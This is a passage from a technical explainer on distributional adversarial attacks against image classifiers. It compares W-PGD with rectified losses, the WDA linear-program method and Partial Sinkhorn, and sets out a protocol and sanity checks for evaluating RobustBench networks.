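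With ReDLR, the average is 12.2 points below AutoAttack's in the maximum norm and 14.1 points below in the Euclidean norm. Of the three losses, only ReDLR gives the large drop that the distributional attacker's extra freedom over a pointwise attacker should produce. With cross-entropy, the average is below AutoAttack's only in the Euclidean norm, by 1.2 points.

The comparison between DLR and ReDLR is the most informative because the two losses are identical on correctly classified images. The differences of 33.5 points in the maximum norm and 17.0 in the Euclidean norm must therefore come from how the attack treats misclassified images. A few misclassified images with very large gradients could account for much of these differences, though the averages can't confirm this. At $p = 2$, the earlier misclassified image with logits 3, 2.9, 2.9 and 0 would receive as much squared budget as 810,000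 correctly classified images with logits 3, 2 and 0.

The DLR and ReDLR results also don't show whether DLR wastes more of the budget on old errors (images misclassified before the attack) or new ones, because ReDLR removes the gradient from both. An evaluator could test this by removing the gradient only from the old errors. If accuracy stayed close to the ReDLR result, most of the waste would come from old errors. If it rose towards the DLR result, the attack would mainly be wasting budget by pushing new errors further than necessary.

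### Which loss to rectify

The experiment strongly supports rectifying DLR, but it does not show that DLR is the best loss to rectify, because Bai and colleagues did not include a rectified cross-entropy or a rectified raw margin. Without rectification, cross-entropy did better than DLR in both norms, so it's quite possible that cross-entropy would also do better with rectification. Evaluators should look for later ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) or run this one themselves, since it requires only a change of loss.

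The ten-image example with distances to error of 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 18 and 25 gives some reason to try this. Suppose there are three classes, the margin falls by 0.35 per unit of movement on every image, and the third logit starts 1 below the second on correctly classified images. As in the earlier DLR example, each logit depends on its own pixels and all logits have equal gradient norms. The table shows how far each image has moved when the budget runs out at $p = 2$ and a radius of 8, if the attack takes very small steps. All the attacks in the table succeed on the images at distances 3, 5 and 7.

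| Loss | Image at 9 | Image at 11 | Image at 14 | Image at 18 | Image at 25 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margin | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 50% |
| Rectified margin | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 40% |
| ReDLR | 9.0 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 30% |
| Rectified cross-entropy | 9.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Ideal attack, no splitting | 9.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

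The rectified margin moves all correct images at the same speed, so the distant ones use as much budget as the image at 11, which just fails to reach its boundary. ReDLR moves the confident images more slowly. Rectified cross-entropy slows them so much that the images cross almost one at a time, nearest first, which is close to the ideal order. Cross-entropy weights low-margin images heavily, which was harmful when they included misclassified images but is useful once those images have no gradient.

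This ranking depends on the assumption that a larger margin means a greater distance. For example, two other images might have margins of 0.5 and 12 that fall by 0.02 and 1.5 per unit of distance, which puts them 25 and 8 units from misclassification. The total squared budget is 128 and the second image needs only 64, but rectified cross-entropy uses nearly all of the budget on the first image and causes no error. The rectified margin and ReDLR both cause an error on the second. Rectified cross-entropy also still tends to push images in a direction between several rival classes. None of these three losses is safe for every network, so it would be reasonable to run more than one and report the lowest accuracy.

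### Faults that remain in ReDLR

ReDLR has no equivalent of the ideal attack's cut-off distance. In the ten-image example, it spends 355 of the 640 units of squared budget on the images at distances 14, 18 and 25, all of which stay correctly classified. Leaving the last two alone would have freed more than enough budget to misclassify the image at 14. ReDLR spends budget on them because the average loss rises whenever a correctly classified image moves closer to its boundary, even if the image is too far away to misclassify.

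Better optimisation would not solve this. Consider one image with a margin of 9 that falls by 0.5 per unit and another with a margin of 1 that falls by 0.1 per unit, so the distances to error are 18 and 10. Under the same assumptions about the logits, ReDLR starts at −0.9 on the first and −0.5 on the second, and rises by 0.05 per unit on both. With a squared budget of 128, the two natural options are:

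| Option | First image moves | Second image moves | Total rise in ReDLR | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal moves | 8 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reach the nearer boundary | 5.3 | 10 | 0.76 | 1 |

Equal moves give the highest possible average loss, so even a perfect maximiser of ReDLR would miss an error that the budget allows. This can't happen in a pointwise attack, because ReDLR is zero only on errors and negative everywhere else. The guarantee that Robey and colleagues prove for the margin loss also holds for ReDLR in pointwise attacks, but not under a shared budget. It fails because the attack still weights images by gradient instead of by distance to error.

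Overshooting wastes budget as well. An image stops only after a step has taken it past the boundary, and ReDLR is flat there, so its gradient can't bring the image back. The waste grows as the attack succeeds, because each round moves the dataset by the same total amount before projection and clipping, however few images still have a gradient. With W-PGD's step size of 0.32 and equal gradient norms, each remaining image moves by 0.48 when 45% of the images are still correct, and by 3.2 when 1% are. A single remaining image out of 10,000 would move by 32. At $p = 2$, an overshoot of 0.48 at a distance of 8 increases the budget used for that error by 12%. Smaller steps reduce the waste but need more rounds. An attacked image may also cross the boundary at a point other than the nearest one, which uses extra budget even if the image stops exactly on the boundary.

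Le and colleagues give some indication of these faults' combined effect. At $p = 2$, they compared the direct output of W-PGD with ReDLR against a method that reuses the attack's results. The method adds results from a run at four times the radius, moves successful images back along a straight line to the boundary, and then reallocates the original budget. Accuracy fell from 46.71% to 31.42% on a CIFAR-10 network, from 14.52% to 8.14% on a CIFAR-100 network and from 15.26% to 8.29% on an ImageNet network. The method changes both the available attacked images and the division of the budget, so these figures don't separate the effects of the individual faults.

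## Finding boundary points first and dividing the budget afterwards

In W-PGD, the direction of an image's gradient determines how the image changes, and its size determines how much of the budget the image receives. WDA, the Wasserstein distributional attack of Le and colleagues, makes these two choices in separate steps. It first uses a surrogate loss to search for misclassified points near each image, then uses the zero-one loss to choose which of those points to spend the budget on.

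Anyone looking up WDA should use the latest revision of the preprint by Le, Dao, Nguyen and Chu, because its title and content differ from those of the 2025 versions.

### Searching for nearby errors

The search treats each correctly classified image separately:

1. Rank the wrong classes by their logits on the original image and keep the highest few (three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet).
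2. For each of these rivals $j$, start from the original image and take up to 16 steps of length δ/4, each in the direction that raises $z_j - z_y$ fastest.
3. Stop at the first point that the classifier gets wrong, whichever wrong class it predicts.
4. Bisect between that point and the last correct one. This means testing the midpoint, keeping the half that has one correct and one wrong end, and repeating, eight times in all.
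5. Compare the errors found for the different rivals and keep the one nearest to the original.

With the maximum norm and a radius of 8/255, each step changes every number in the image by 2/255. Suppose the path first reaches a misclassified point at the fifth step, 10 units of 1/255 from the original, and the boundary lies at 8.6. The last correctly classified point is at 8, so bisection tests 9 (wrong), 8.5 (right), 8.75 (wrong), 8.625 (wrong) and so on. After eight tests, it returns a misclassified point at 8.602. At $p = 2$, this point uses 74 units of squared budget, compared with 100 for the point at 10.

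The search takes steps of a fixed length, so a confident prediction or a large logit scale doesn't affect how far it moves an image. It also targets one rival class at a time, which avoids the averaging over classes that misdirects cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues' BETA attack also targets one class at a time, but it keeps the point with the highest loss inside a fixed radius, whereas WDA's search keeps the nearest misclassified point.

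On CIFAR-10, the search needs at most 3 × 16 = 48 gradients per image, about as many as 50 rounds of W-PGD, and fewer whenever it finds an error early. On ImageNet, it needs at most 160. The search handles each image independently, so an evaluator can use batches of any size without weakening the attack. The budget stage then needs only one distance per image. An evaluator can reuse these distances for a different order $p$, while W-PGD would need a new run.

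The search can miss the nearest error if the path curves away from it, or if the nearest wrong class ranks fourth on the original image. An evaluator can reduce the second risk on CIFAR-10 by trying all nine wrong classes, which takes up to three times the computation. Missing the nearest error makes the attack weaker but never invalid, because the search still returns the true distance to an actual error.

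The published algorithm never clips pixels to their valid range, and Le and colleagues define an input as any vector of real numbers, so the algorithm could find errors at points that are not valid images, such as those with negative brightness. Evaluators should clip after every step or check that the released code does so.

### The linear program

After the search, each image has a set of candidates, consisting of the original and any errors found. Let $d_{ik}$ be the distance from image $i$ to its candidate $k$, and let $\ell_{ik}$ be the candidate's zero-one loss. The attacker chooses the weight $w_{ik}$ that travels from the image to the candidate:

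$$\max_{w \geq 0} \; \sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,\ell_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k w_{ik} = \frac{1}{N} \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, d_{ik}^{\,p} \leq \delta^p$$

The objective is the error rate of the attacked dataset. The first constraint preserves each image's total weight, and the second enforces the shared budget. The objective and both constraints are linear in $w$, even though the classifier is nonlinear, because the search has already fixed the candidates and their distances.

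Consider three photographs at $p = 2$ and a radius of 8, so the squared budget is 3 × 64 = 192. The search has found errors for the cat at distances 6 and 9, for the ship at 10, and for a frog at 12. The program has this solution:

| Photograph | Candidate | Squared distance | Share of the photograph's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Error at 6 | 36 | 100% |
| Cat | Error at 9 | 81 | 0% |
| Ship | Error at 10 | 100 | 100% |
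| Frog | Error at 12 | 144 | 39% |
| Frog | Original | 0 | 61% |

The cat and the ship use 136 units, and the remaining 56 cover 39% of the frog. The error rate is 2.39/3, or 79.6%, so accuracy is 20.4%. If the search had found only the cat's error at 9, the frog would have received 11 units instead of 56, and accuracy would have been 30.8%.

The attacked dataset in this solution has four distinct points, one more than the number of photographs. With $N$ images, there is always an optimal solution with at most $N + 1$ points. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of positive weights is at most the number of constraints, not counting $w \geq 0$. Here there are $N$ constraints for the images and one for the budget. Each image has at least one positive weight, because its weights must add up to $1/N$. That leaves at most one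 extra positive weight, so the attack splits at most one image, between two points.

A swapping argument leads to the same conclusion. If a solution split two images, the attacker could shift a little budget from one to the other without changing the total. If this changed the error rate, a shift in one of the two directions would raise it. If it didn't, the attacker could keep shifting until one of the images was no longer split.

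With the zero-one loss, only the nearest error on each photograph matters, so the linear program becomes the fractional knapsack problem, using the distances found by the search instead of the exact ones. An evaluator can then sort these distances rather than run a solver. The general program is useful for other losses, such as cross-entropy, which assign different values to different errors.

At $p = \infty$, the attacker discards every candidate further away than δ and moves the image to an error if one remains.

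### Results on 18 networks

Le and colleagues tested WDA on ten CIFAR-10, four CIFAR-100 and four ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They used all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 ImageNet images, with the maximum norm and orders 1, 2 and ∞. The radius was 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

They also gave WDA candidates from APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, W-PGD with ReDLR, and the minimum-margin attack (MM), a pointwise attack that optimises the margin. For each attack, they collected the points from runs at radius δ and 4δ, then added the boundary points found by 12 rounds of bisection between each original image and the misclassified points found for it. The final division always used the budget for δ.

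On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a fairly small network, WDA lowers distributional accuracy from 46.71% to 31.42% at $p = 2$ by reusing W-PGD's results. With its own search, WDA reaches 25.19%. Plain W-PGD therefore overstates this network's distributional accuracy by at least 21 points.

The next table shows the average accuracy (in percent) and average running time (in minutes on one H100 GPU) for each source of candidates.

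| Dataset | Measure | WDA's own search | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | MM | W-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | p = 1 | 17.97 | 25.17 | 28.74 | 22.43 | 21.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | p = 2 | 29.52 | 40.41 | 43.40 | 36.91 | 33.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Minutes | 21 | 56 | 57 | 25 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | p = 1 | 2.80 | 6.16 | 8.47 | 2.43 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | p = 2 | 9.08 | 20.63 | 23.11 | 13.53 | 14.21 |
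| CIFAR-100 | Minutes | 22 | 45 | 45 | 19 | 44 |
| ImageNet | p = 1 | 8.84 | 13.47 | 15.74 | 11.42 | 13.53 |
| ImageNet | p = 2 | 17.71 | 28.26 | 30.71 | 24.49 | 25.06 |
| ImageNet | Minutes | 48 | 35 | 36 | 19 | 73 |

At $p = 2$, WDA's own search beats the best alternative by 4 to 7 points on each dataset. The individual results for plain W-PGD at $p = 2$ average 45.6% on CIFAR-10, 23.2% on CIFAR-100 and 35.1% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 averages include one undefended network, whose accuracy at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ is zero under every attack. Excluding it would raise those averages and slightly widen the gaps.

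Le and colleagues both developed the method and ran these tests. They chose the step length, the number of steps and the number of rivals for their search, but left the other attacks at their default settings and ran them at only two radii. A run at 2δ would probably have found closer errors for many images than bisection from 4δ did, so a better-tuned comparison might narrow the gap. They have released their code, which makes an independent test fairly easy.

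### Where the gain over W-PGD comes from

Three things could have caused the fall from 46.71% to 31.42% on the ResNet-18: the new division of the budget, the extra candidates from the run at four times the radius, and bisection. The three photographs show how these depend on one another.

Suppose W-PGD at a radius of 8 moves the cat by 9, the ship by 7 and the frog by 7.8, so only the cat becomes an error. At a radius of 32, it moves them by 36, 20 and 37, and all three become errors. Straight lines from the originals to the errors cross the boundary at 6, 10 and 12. With the budget for a radius of 8, the best division gives:

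| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run at 8 | 66.7% |
| Run at 8, with bisection | 66.7% |
| Runs at 8 and 32 | 57.4% |
| Runs at 8 and 32, with bisection | 20.4% |

The accuracy of W-PGD's own output is also 66.7%. This equality holds on any dataset. The errors in a valid W-PGD result already fit within the budget together, so dividing the budget again can't add to them. Bisection reduces how much of the budget these errors use, but the attacker has no other errors to add with what is left. An improvement requires errors on further images, which come from the run at the larger radius. That run exceeds the budget, so it is not a valid attack by itself, but it becomes useful once the attacker selects errors that fit within the original budget.

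So without the larger run, the 15-point gain on the ResNet-18 would disappear. Adding the bisected points to the larger run lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, across the three datasets and the four other attacks. Because this range combines several attacks, it doesn't show how much of the gain on any one network came from bisection. At $p = \infty$, bisection lowered the average by only 1 to 2 points for W-PGD and by at most 0.03 for the rest. W-PGD moves some images further than δ, and shortening those displacements can bring an error back inside the radius.

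The further fall from 31.42% to 25.19% comes from the search, since both results were obtained with the same linear program and bisection. W-PGD at 4δ searches for a high loss far from the original, and the straight line back may cross the boundary well away from its closest point to the original. WDA's own search stops at the first error on its path, which is more likely to be close to the original.

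The choice of surrogate loss also affects the candidates. On the ResNet-18 at $p = \infty$, APGD gives a slightly lower accuracy with DLR (57.58%) than with cross-entropy (58.39%). At $p = 2$ the order reverses, with 40.59% for DLR and 36.42% for cross-entropy, and cross-entropy gives the lower accuracy on all 17 defended networks. The attacks differ only in their loss, so a loss's pointwise ranking can mislead an evaluator who works at finite $p$, even when the loss is not used to divide the budget. Le and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

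### Where other searches do better

In the pointwise test ($p = \infty$), AutoAttack gave the lowest accuracy on all three networks where Le and colleagues ran it. They limited it to three because of its running time (104 minutes on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, against 4 for WDA's own search). On that ResNet-18, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 55.54%, compared with 58.54% for WDA's search. At $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, AutoAttack's candidates never gave the lowest accuracy. A pointwise test depends only on whether an attack finds an error inside δ, whereas a test at finite $p$ also depends on how small a perturbation the attack needs for images further from the decision boundary.

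MM's candidates give the lowest average accuracy on CIFAR-100 at $p = 1$, and its runs are the fastest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. W-PGD does best at $p = 1$ on the smallest CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, where its candidates reduce accuracy to 0.00%. WDA's own search does worst on these two networks, leaving accuracy at 2.03% and 1.30%.

The likely cause is the limited range of the search. Sixteen steps of δ/4 can move an image at most 4δ, and the pointwise attacks have the same limit. W-PGD at 4δ shares its budget across images, so it can move single images further. At $p = 1$ the budget is often large enough for such moves, but the other searches can't find errors that far away. An evaluator can detect this problem by checking whether the linear program left part of the budget unused while accuracy was still above zero. If it did, the search should take more steps.

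As a last resort, the attack can bisect between the image and a photograph of another class that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier's output for that photograph counts as an error under the original image's label, so bisection always finds a boundary point, though often one so far from the image that reaching it uses much of the budget.

Evaluators can also pool candidates from several searches. An extra candidate never raises the accuracy that the linear program finds, because the attacker can ignore it. Running both WDA's own search and MM would take about 46 minutes per CIFAR-10 network on average, compared with 49 for W-PGD, and the combined attack would be at least as strong as one using either search alone.

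### Minimum-distance attacks

Most of the attacks above look for a high loss inside a fixed radius. Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest displacement that causes an error, which is exactly the quantity that the division of the budget needs. Besides the CW attack, Le and colleagues name four as possible sources of candidates:

- DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes.
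- DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) shrinks the displacement whenever the current point is an error and enlarges it otherwise, while the gradient adjusts the direction.
- FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) adapts its radius in a similar way and works with several norms.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) repeatedly projects onto an approximation of the boundary while staying close to the original. It is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

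Their tests include FAB only as part of AutoAttack and none of the others, so it is unknown whether these attacks would beat WDA's own search. Bai and colleagues' ImageNet comparison with CW gives some reason to think they might. Using the CW points directly would have produced all 1,000 errors within the same budget that W-PGD used to produce 934, though CW was much slower.

The attack should use the same norm as the threat model. DDN minimises the Euclidean distance, so it may concentrate the change in a few pixels, which makes the change large under the maximum norm. WDA can still use a boundary point found this way if it measures the distance in the threat model's norm.

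The W-PGD variant from He and colleagues, which updates the size and direction of each displacement separately, could also supply candidates. Its directions would matter more than its sizes, because bisection and the linear program replace the sizes.

### Partial Sinkhorn

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) starts from the same criticism as Bai and colleagues, that an attack on the average loss wastes budget on images that are already misclassified. To address this, it keeps the surrogate loss and adds a penalty on how the attack moves brightness. The method works at $p = 1$, a case the theorem behind W-PGD excludes.

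They measure displacement by the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixels, and limit the average of this sum over the dataset. They then rewrite each displacement as a transport problem inside the image. The brightness of the pixels adds up to 1, and moving an amount $m$ from one pixel to any other counts as a displacement of $2m$. This matches the sum of the absolute changes, since one pixel loses $m$ and the other gains $m$. Because the total brightness is fixed, the attack can't brighten or darken an image overall.

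The penalty is an entropy term with strength λ, which favours plans that spread brightness over many pixels. It leads to a simple update. Let $x_j$ be the brightness of pixel $j$, $g_k$ the gradient of the loss at pixel $k$, and $C_{jk}$ the cost, which is 0 if $j = k$ and 2 otherwise. The amount that moves from $j$ to $k$ is

$$P_{jk} = x_j \, \frac{e^{g_k/\lambda \,-\, \gamma C_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{g_l/\lambda \,-\, \gamma C_{jl}}}$$

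The algorithm moves brightness towards the pixels where it raises the loss most, while γ penalizes movement. All images share the same γ, which the algorithm adjusts until the total movement meets the budget. It then recomputes the gradients at the new images and repeats.

The update adapts the projected Sinkhorn method of Wong, Schmidt and Kolter. An ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the rows and columns of the transport plan in turn until they match a known starting image and target. The attack has to find the target, so Bertolace and colleagues rescale only the rows and therefore call the method partial.

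The entropy penalty weakens the influence of steep gradients on every image, whether or not the classifier is right, while rectification removes that influence on misclassified images. The penalty also makes every image use some of the shared budget. With a γ of 5, the attack still moves 3.4% of the brightness in a 784-pixel image that has no gradient. Rectifying the loss would therefore not stop this attack from using budget on images that were already misclassified.

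Bertolace and colleagues prove that if a subsequence of the algorithm's results converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the penalised problem, though it may not be the best solution. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the input, which is true for a linear classifier with cross-entropy but generally not for a deep network.

The experiments stay within this limit. In the first, 1,000 points in two dimensions belong to two classes that a straight line can separate. Without the penalty, the attack pushes misclassified points far into the wrong class. With it, points near the boundary move just across. (The description gives each point a limit of 0.1, which would make this a pointwise test.)

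The second experiment compares Partial Sinkhorn with FGSM, which takes a single sign step, on linear classifiers that distinguish 0 from 1 or 3 from 8 in MNIST. At the same average absolute change, Partial Sinkhorn lowers accuracy more, with the clearest advantage when the changes are small. FGSM is a weak baseline on this measure because it changes every pixel by the same amount, including those that barely affect the prediction. Each image's exact distance to misclassification is also easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two classes, so the experiment could have included the ideal attack. That comparison would have shown how much of the budget the entropy penalty saves.

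The method may still be useful as a search at $p = 1$ when the threat model counts the total change to an image. The published algorithm fills a transport matrix with one entry for each pair of pixels, about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image. But the transport cost is the same for every pair of different pixels, so an evaluator could compute the sums without storing the matrix. WDA's linear program could then take the resulting errors as candidates and drop the budget that Partial Sinkhorn used on other images. These errors would probably be poor candidates under the maximum norm, because an attack limited by the total change gains most from changing a few influential pixels by a large amount.

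## Evaluating RobustBench models and checking the result

To run these attacks on real networks, evaluators usually take the networks from RobustBench, which combines a public leaderboard with a library of more than 120 trained classifiers. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, aims to measure a classifier's robustness as accurately as a reasonable amount of computation allows. The benchmark restricts which classifiers may enter because many earlier defences made the standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust.

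### What a leaderboard score measures

Each RobustBench score is a pointwise adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, the radius is 8/255 in the maximum norm or 1/2 in the Euclidean norm. AutoAttack combines APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, the minimum-distance attack FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. An evaluator can choose the best attack for each image separately because each image has its own perturbation limit. If the images shared a budget, the evaluator would also have to add up their displacements.

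The RobustBench leaderboard has had fairly little recent activity, and by the end of February 2026 its code repository had gone 11 months without an update. The newest CIFAR-10 networks that Le and colleagues tested come from two 2024 papers, and the largest keeps 73.82% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest pointwise attack they ran on it. The best network in the 2023 tables of Bai and colleagues keeps 70.69%. The maintainers still invite stronger attacks, especially on classifiers for which AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate, but these would only make the pointwise scores more accurate.

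A pointwise score of 66% at 8/255 means that the attack found errors within 8/255 for about a third of the images. It doesn't measure how far the other images are from an error, which could be 9/255 or 30/255. This distance matters a lot at $p = 2$, because the attacker has budget left over for images just outside the radius.

### A protocol for the distributional test

1. Choose networks from one RobustBench list, so that all of them defend against the same norm, and record the exact checkpoints. Reproduce a known score before doing anything else. RobustBench's installation guide uses a network called `Carmon2019Unlabeled`, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255. An evaluator who gets a different number has probably loaded the images or the network incorrectly.
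2. Attack the whole test set: 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and RobustBench's fixed selection of 5,000 for ImageNet.
3. Run $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$ at the same radii. Bai and colleagues use 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in the maximum norm, and 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in the Euclidean norm. As a rough conversion, they note that changing a third of an image's numbers by 4/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1/2.
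4. Add pointwise runs at larger radii, such as 12/255, 16/255 and 24/255. These provide a check on the distributional result.
5. Use AutoAttack for the pointwise runs where time allows. For $p = 2$, run W-PGD with at least two rectified losses as well as WDA with its own search, and take the lowest accuracy.
6. Report the clean accuracy, the accuracy under each attack, the largest displacement, and how much of the budget went to initial errors, new errors and images that stayed correct.

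The report should also name any networks the evaluator left out. Bai and colleagues dropped the undefended networks, one network with an unusual architecture (`Kang2021Stable`), and the MMA network for which PGD gives a much higher accuracy than AutoAttack. Excluding the MMA network is sensible because W-PGD also follows gradients and would probably fail on it.

### How the rankings change

Bai and colleagues list 61 CIFAR-10 networks for the maximum norm. The table shows six of them at a radius of 8/255, with AutoAttack at $p = \infty$ and W-PGD with ReDLR at $p = 2$. It uses RobustBench's names, in which "extra" means that the developers trained on additional photographs and "ddpm" means that they used images generated by a diffusion model.

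| Network | Accuracy at p = ∞ | Rank | Accuracy at p = 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16` | 70.69% | 1 | 55.17% | 3 |
| `Rebuffi2021Fixing_70_16_cutmix_extra` | 66.58% | 3 | 47.97% | 19 |
| `Gowal2021Improving_70_16_ddpm_100m` | 66.11% | 4 | 59.34% | 1 |
| `Sehwag2021Proxy_ResNest152` | 62.79% | 13 | 56.67% | 2 |
| `Zhang2020Geometry` | 59.64% | 24 | 53.50% | 5 |
| `Chen2020Adversarial` | 51.56% | 54 | 29.66% | 61 |

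The Rebuffi and Gowal networks are half a point apart on the leaderboard but 11.4 points apart at $p = 2$. Their order also depends on the radius:

| Radius | Rebuffi, p = ∞ | Gowal, p = ∞ | Rebuffi, p = 2 | Gowal, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 92.23% | 88.74% | 92.23% | 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 88.02% | 84.76% | 81.21% | 80.48% |
| 4/255 | 82.76% | 80.08% | 70.39% | 73.27% |
| 8/255 | 66.58% | 66.11% | 47.97% | 59.34% |

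An evaluator who tested only at 2/255 would rank the Rebuffi network higher under both threat models.

Random variation between runs can't explain gaps this large. Le and colleagues reran W-PGD on five of the same networks, and their results at 8/255 differ from those of Bai and colleagues by at most 0.9 points.

The Euclidean results change less at the top. At a radius of 1/2, the two Wang2023 networks rank first and second under both threat models, but the Rebuffi network with extra photographs falls from third to eighth. (The published table of these results has a misprinted caption that names the maximum norm, and it labels the last radius 1/8 instead of 1/2.)

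### Different distances or an uneven attack

The rankings could change because the networks differ in how large a perturbation their images need to be misclassified. If many of the Rebuffi network's images needed just over 8/255 and few of the Gowal network's did, a distributional attacker would gain more on the Rebuffi network. W-PGD could also work better on some networks than on others, and its $p = 2$ ranking would then partly reflect how well the attack works on each network.

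The pointwise figures can help to separate these explanations, because each pointwise error also gives an upper limit on an image's distance to error. The Gowal network loses 3.98% of the test set at a pointwise radius of 2/255, another 4.68% by 4/255 and another 13.97% by 8/255. In squared units of 1/255, averaged over the test set, causing all of these errors uses at most

$$0.0398 \times 4 + 0.0468 \times 16 + 0.1397 \times 64 \approx 9.8$$

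At $p = 2$, a radius of 4/255 allows an average squared perturbation size of 16, in units of $(1/255)^2$. This is enough for an attacker to cause every error that AutoAttack causes at 8/255, so the network's true distributional accuracy at 4/255 is at most 66.11%. W-PGD's estimate of 73.27% is therefore at least 7.16 points too high.

The same calculation works for the other five networks. In each case the errors within 8/255 fit into the budget for 4/255, so the pointwise accuracy at 8/255 is an upper bound on the distributional accuracy at 4/255.

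| Network | W-PGD at 4/255, p = 2 | Ceiling | Minimum overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2020 | 51.23% | 51.56% | none |
| Wang2023 | 73.95% | 70.69% | 3.3 points |
| Rebuffi2021 | 70.39% | 66.58% | 3.8 points |
| Gowal2021 | 73.27% | 66.11% | 7.2 points |
| Sehwag2021 | 70.78% | 62.79% | 8.0 points |
| Zhang2020 | 73.45% | 59.64% | 13.8 points |

The three networks that rise in the $p = 2$ ranking have the largest minimum overestimates, and the three that fall have the smallest. This suggests that an uneven attack accounts for much of the change in ranking, but doesn't prove it, because a network with a small minimum could still have a large overestimate.

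At 8/255 the published figures show what W-PGD's results would imply if they were exact, though they don't give a ceiling. The budget averages 64 per image. On the Gowal network, the errors within 8/255 use at most 9.8 of this, which leaves at least 54. If the true accuracy were 59.34%, an ideal attacker would use all of the remainder on only 6.8% more of the test set, at a root mean square distance of at least 28/255. Pointwise accuracy would then fall by at most 0.3 points per unit between 8/255 and 28/255, compared with 3.5 between 4/255 and 8/255. Such a sudden levelling-off seems very unlikely. For the Rebuffi network, the corresponding distance is 17/255 and the fall slows less sharply, from 4.0 points per unit to at most 2.1. W-PGD's result is probably too high on both networks, and more so on the Gowal network.

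If a single pointwise run at 28/255 brings the Gowal network's accuracy below 59.34%, then W-PGD has not found the worst case at 8/255. Runs at several radii up to 28/255 would give an upper bound on each network's worst-case accuracy, and the evaluator could compare these bounds.

Le and colleagues provide more direct evidence of an uneven attack. On the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks they test, accuracy at $p = 2$ is 11.6 to 24.9 points higher under W-PGD than under WDA with its own search. The gap is smallest on a 2023 network by Xu and colleagues and largest on a 2020 network by Wong and colleagues.

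Their results also suggest that some ranking changes are real. The table compares the Xu network with the larger Wang2023 network at 8/255:

| Test | Xu 2023 | Wang 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy at p = ∞ | 65.84% | 70.84% |
| W-PGD at p = 2 | 52.38% | 55.57% |
| WDA's own search at p = 2 | 40.76% | 38.32% |
| WDA's own search at p = 1 | 27.69% | 24.87% |

The Wang network is 5 points ahead in the pointwise test but falls behind at $p = 2$ and $p = 1$ under the stronger attack. W-PGD does not show this reversal. A better attack on the Xu network could still restore the original order, because all of these figures are upper estimates. A change in rank under W-PGD is weak evidence about the networks unless it also appears under several other attacks.

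### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Bai and colleagues also tested all the RobustBench networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using only the maximum norm because RobustBench had no Euclidean networks for these datasets. They ran PGD with cross-entropy and DLR for the pointwise test, and W-PGD with ReDLR for the distributional test with $p = 2$. Both tests used 50 steps. Accuracy again dropped when the attacker could share the budget across images. The paper presents these results in scatter plots without a table, so readers can't rank individual networks from it.

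Le and colleagues ran W-PGD on eight networks. On four CIFAR-100 networks at 8/255, accuracy at $p = 2$ was 13 to 15 points lower than under the pointwise MM attack. On four ImageNet networks at 4/255, it was 8 to 11 points lower. The ranking by accuracy did not change on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, two networks swapped places, but they were only half a point apart to begin with.

### Signs that an attack has failed

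An adversarial accuracy that is too high looks just like a robust classifier, so evaluators need checks that don't depend on knowing the answer.

| Check | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|
| Compare p = 2 with p = ∞ at the same radius | Accuracy is higher at p = 2 |
| Compare p = 2 with the ceiling from larger pointwise radii | Accuracy is above the ceiling |
| Run several radii | Accuracy rises as the radius grows |
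| Measure the final distance of the dataset | Budget is left over while some images are still correct |
| Add up the displacements of initial errors | Their share of the budget is above zero |
| Measure the final distance of each batch | Every batch is at exactly δ |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Compare pointwise PGD with AutoAttack | PGD gives a much higher accuracy |

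The comparison at equal radius detects the worst failures, such as W-PGD with DLR, which gave an average accuracy more than 20 points above AutoAttack's, but passing it is weak evidence that an attack works well. On the Gowal network, W-PGD with ReDLR gives a lower accuracy at $p = 2$ than AutoAttack does at $p = \infty$ for the same radius, yet its accuracy at 4/255 is still 7.2 points above the ceiling. The ceiling is the stricter test and needs only some extra pointwise runs.

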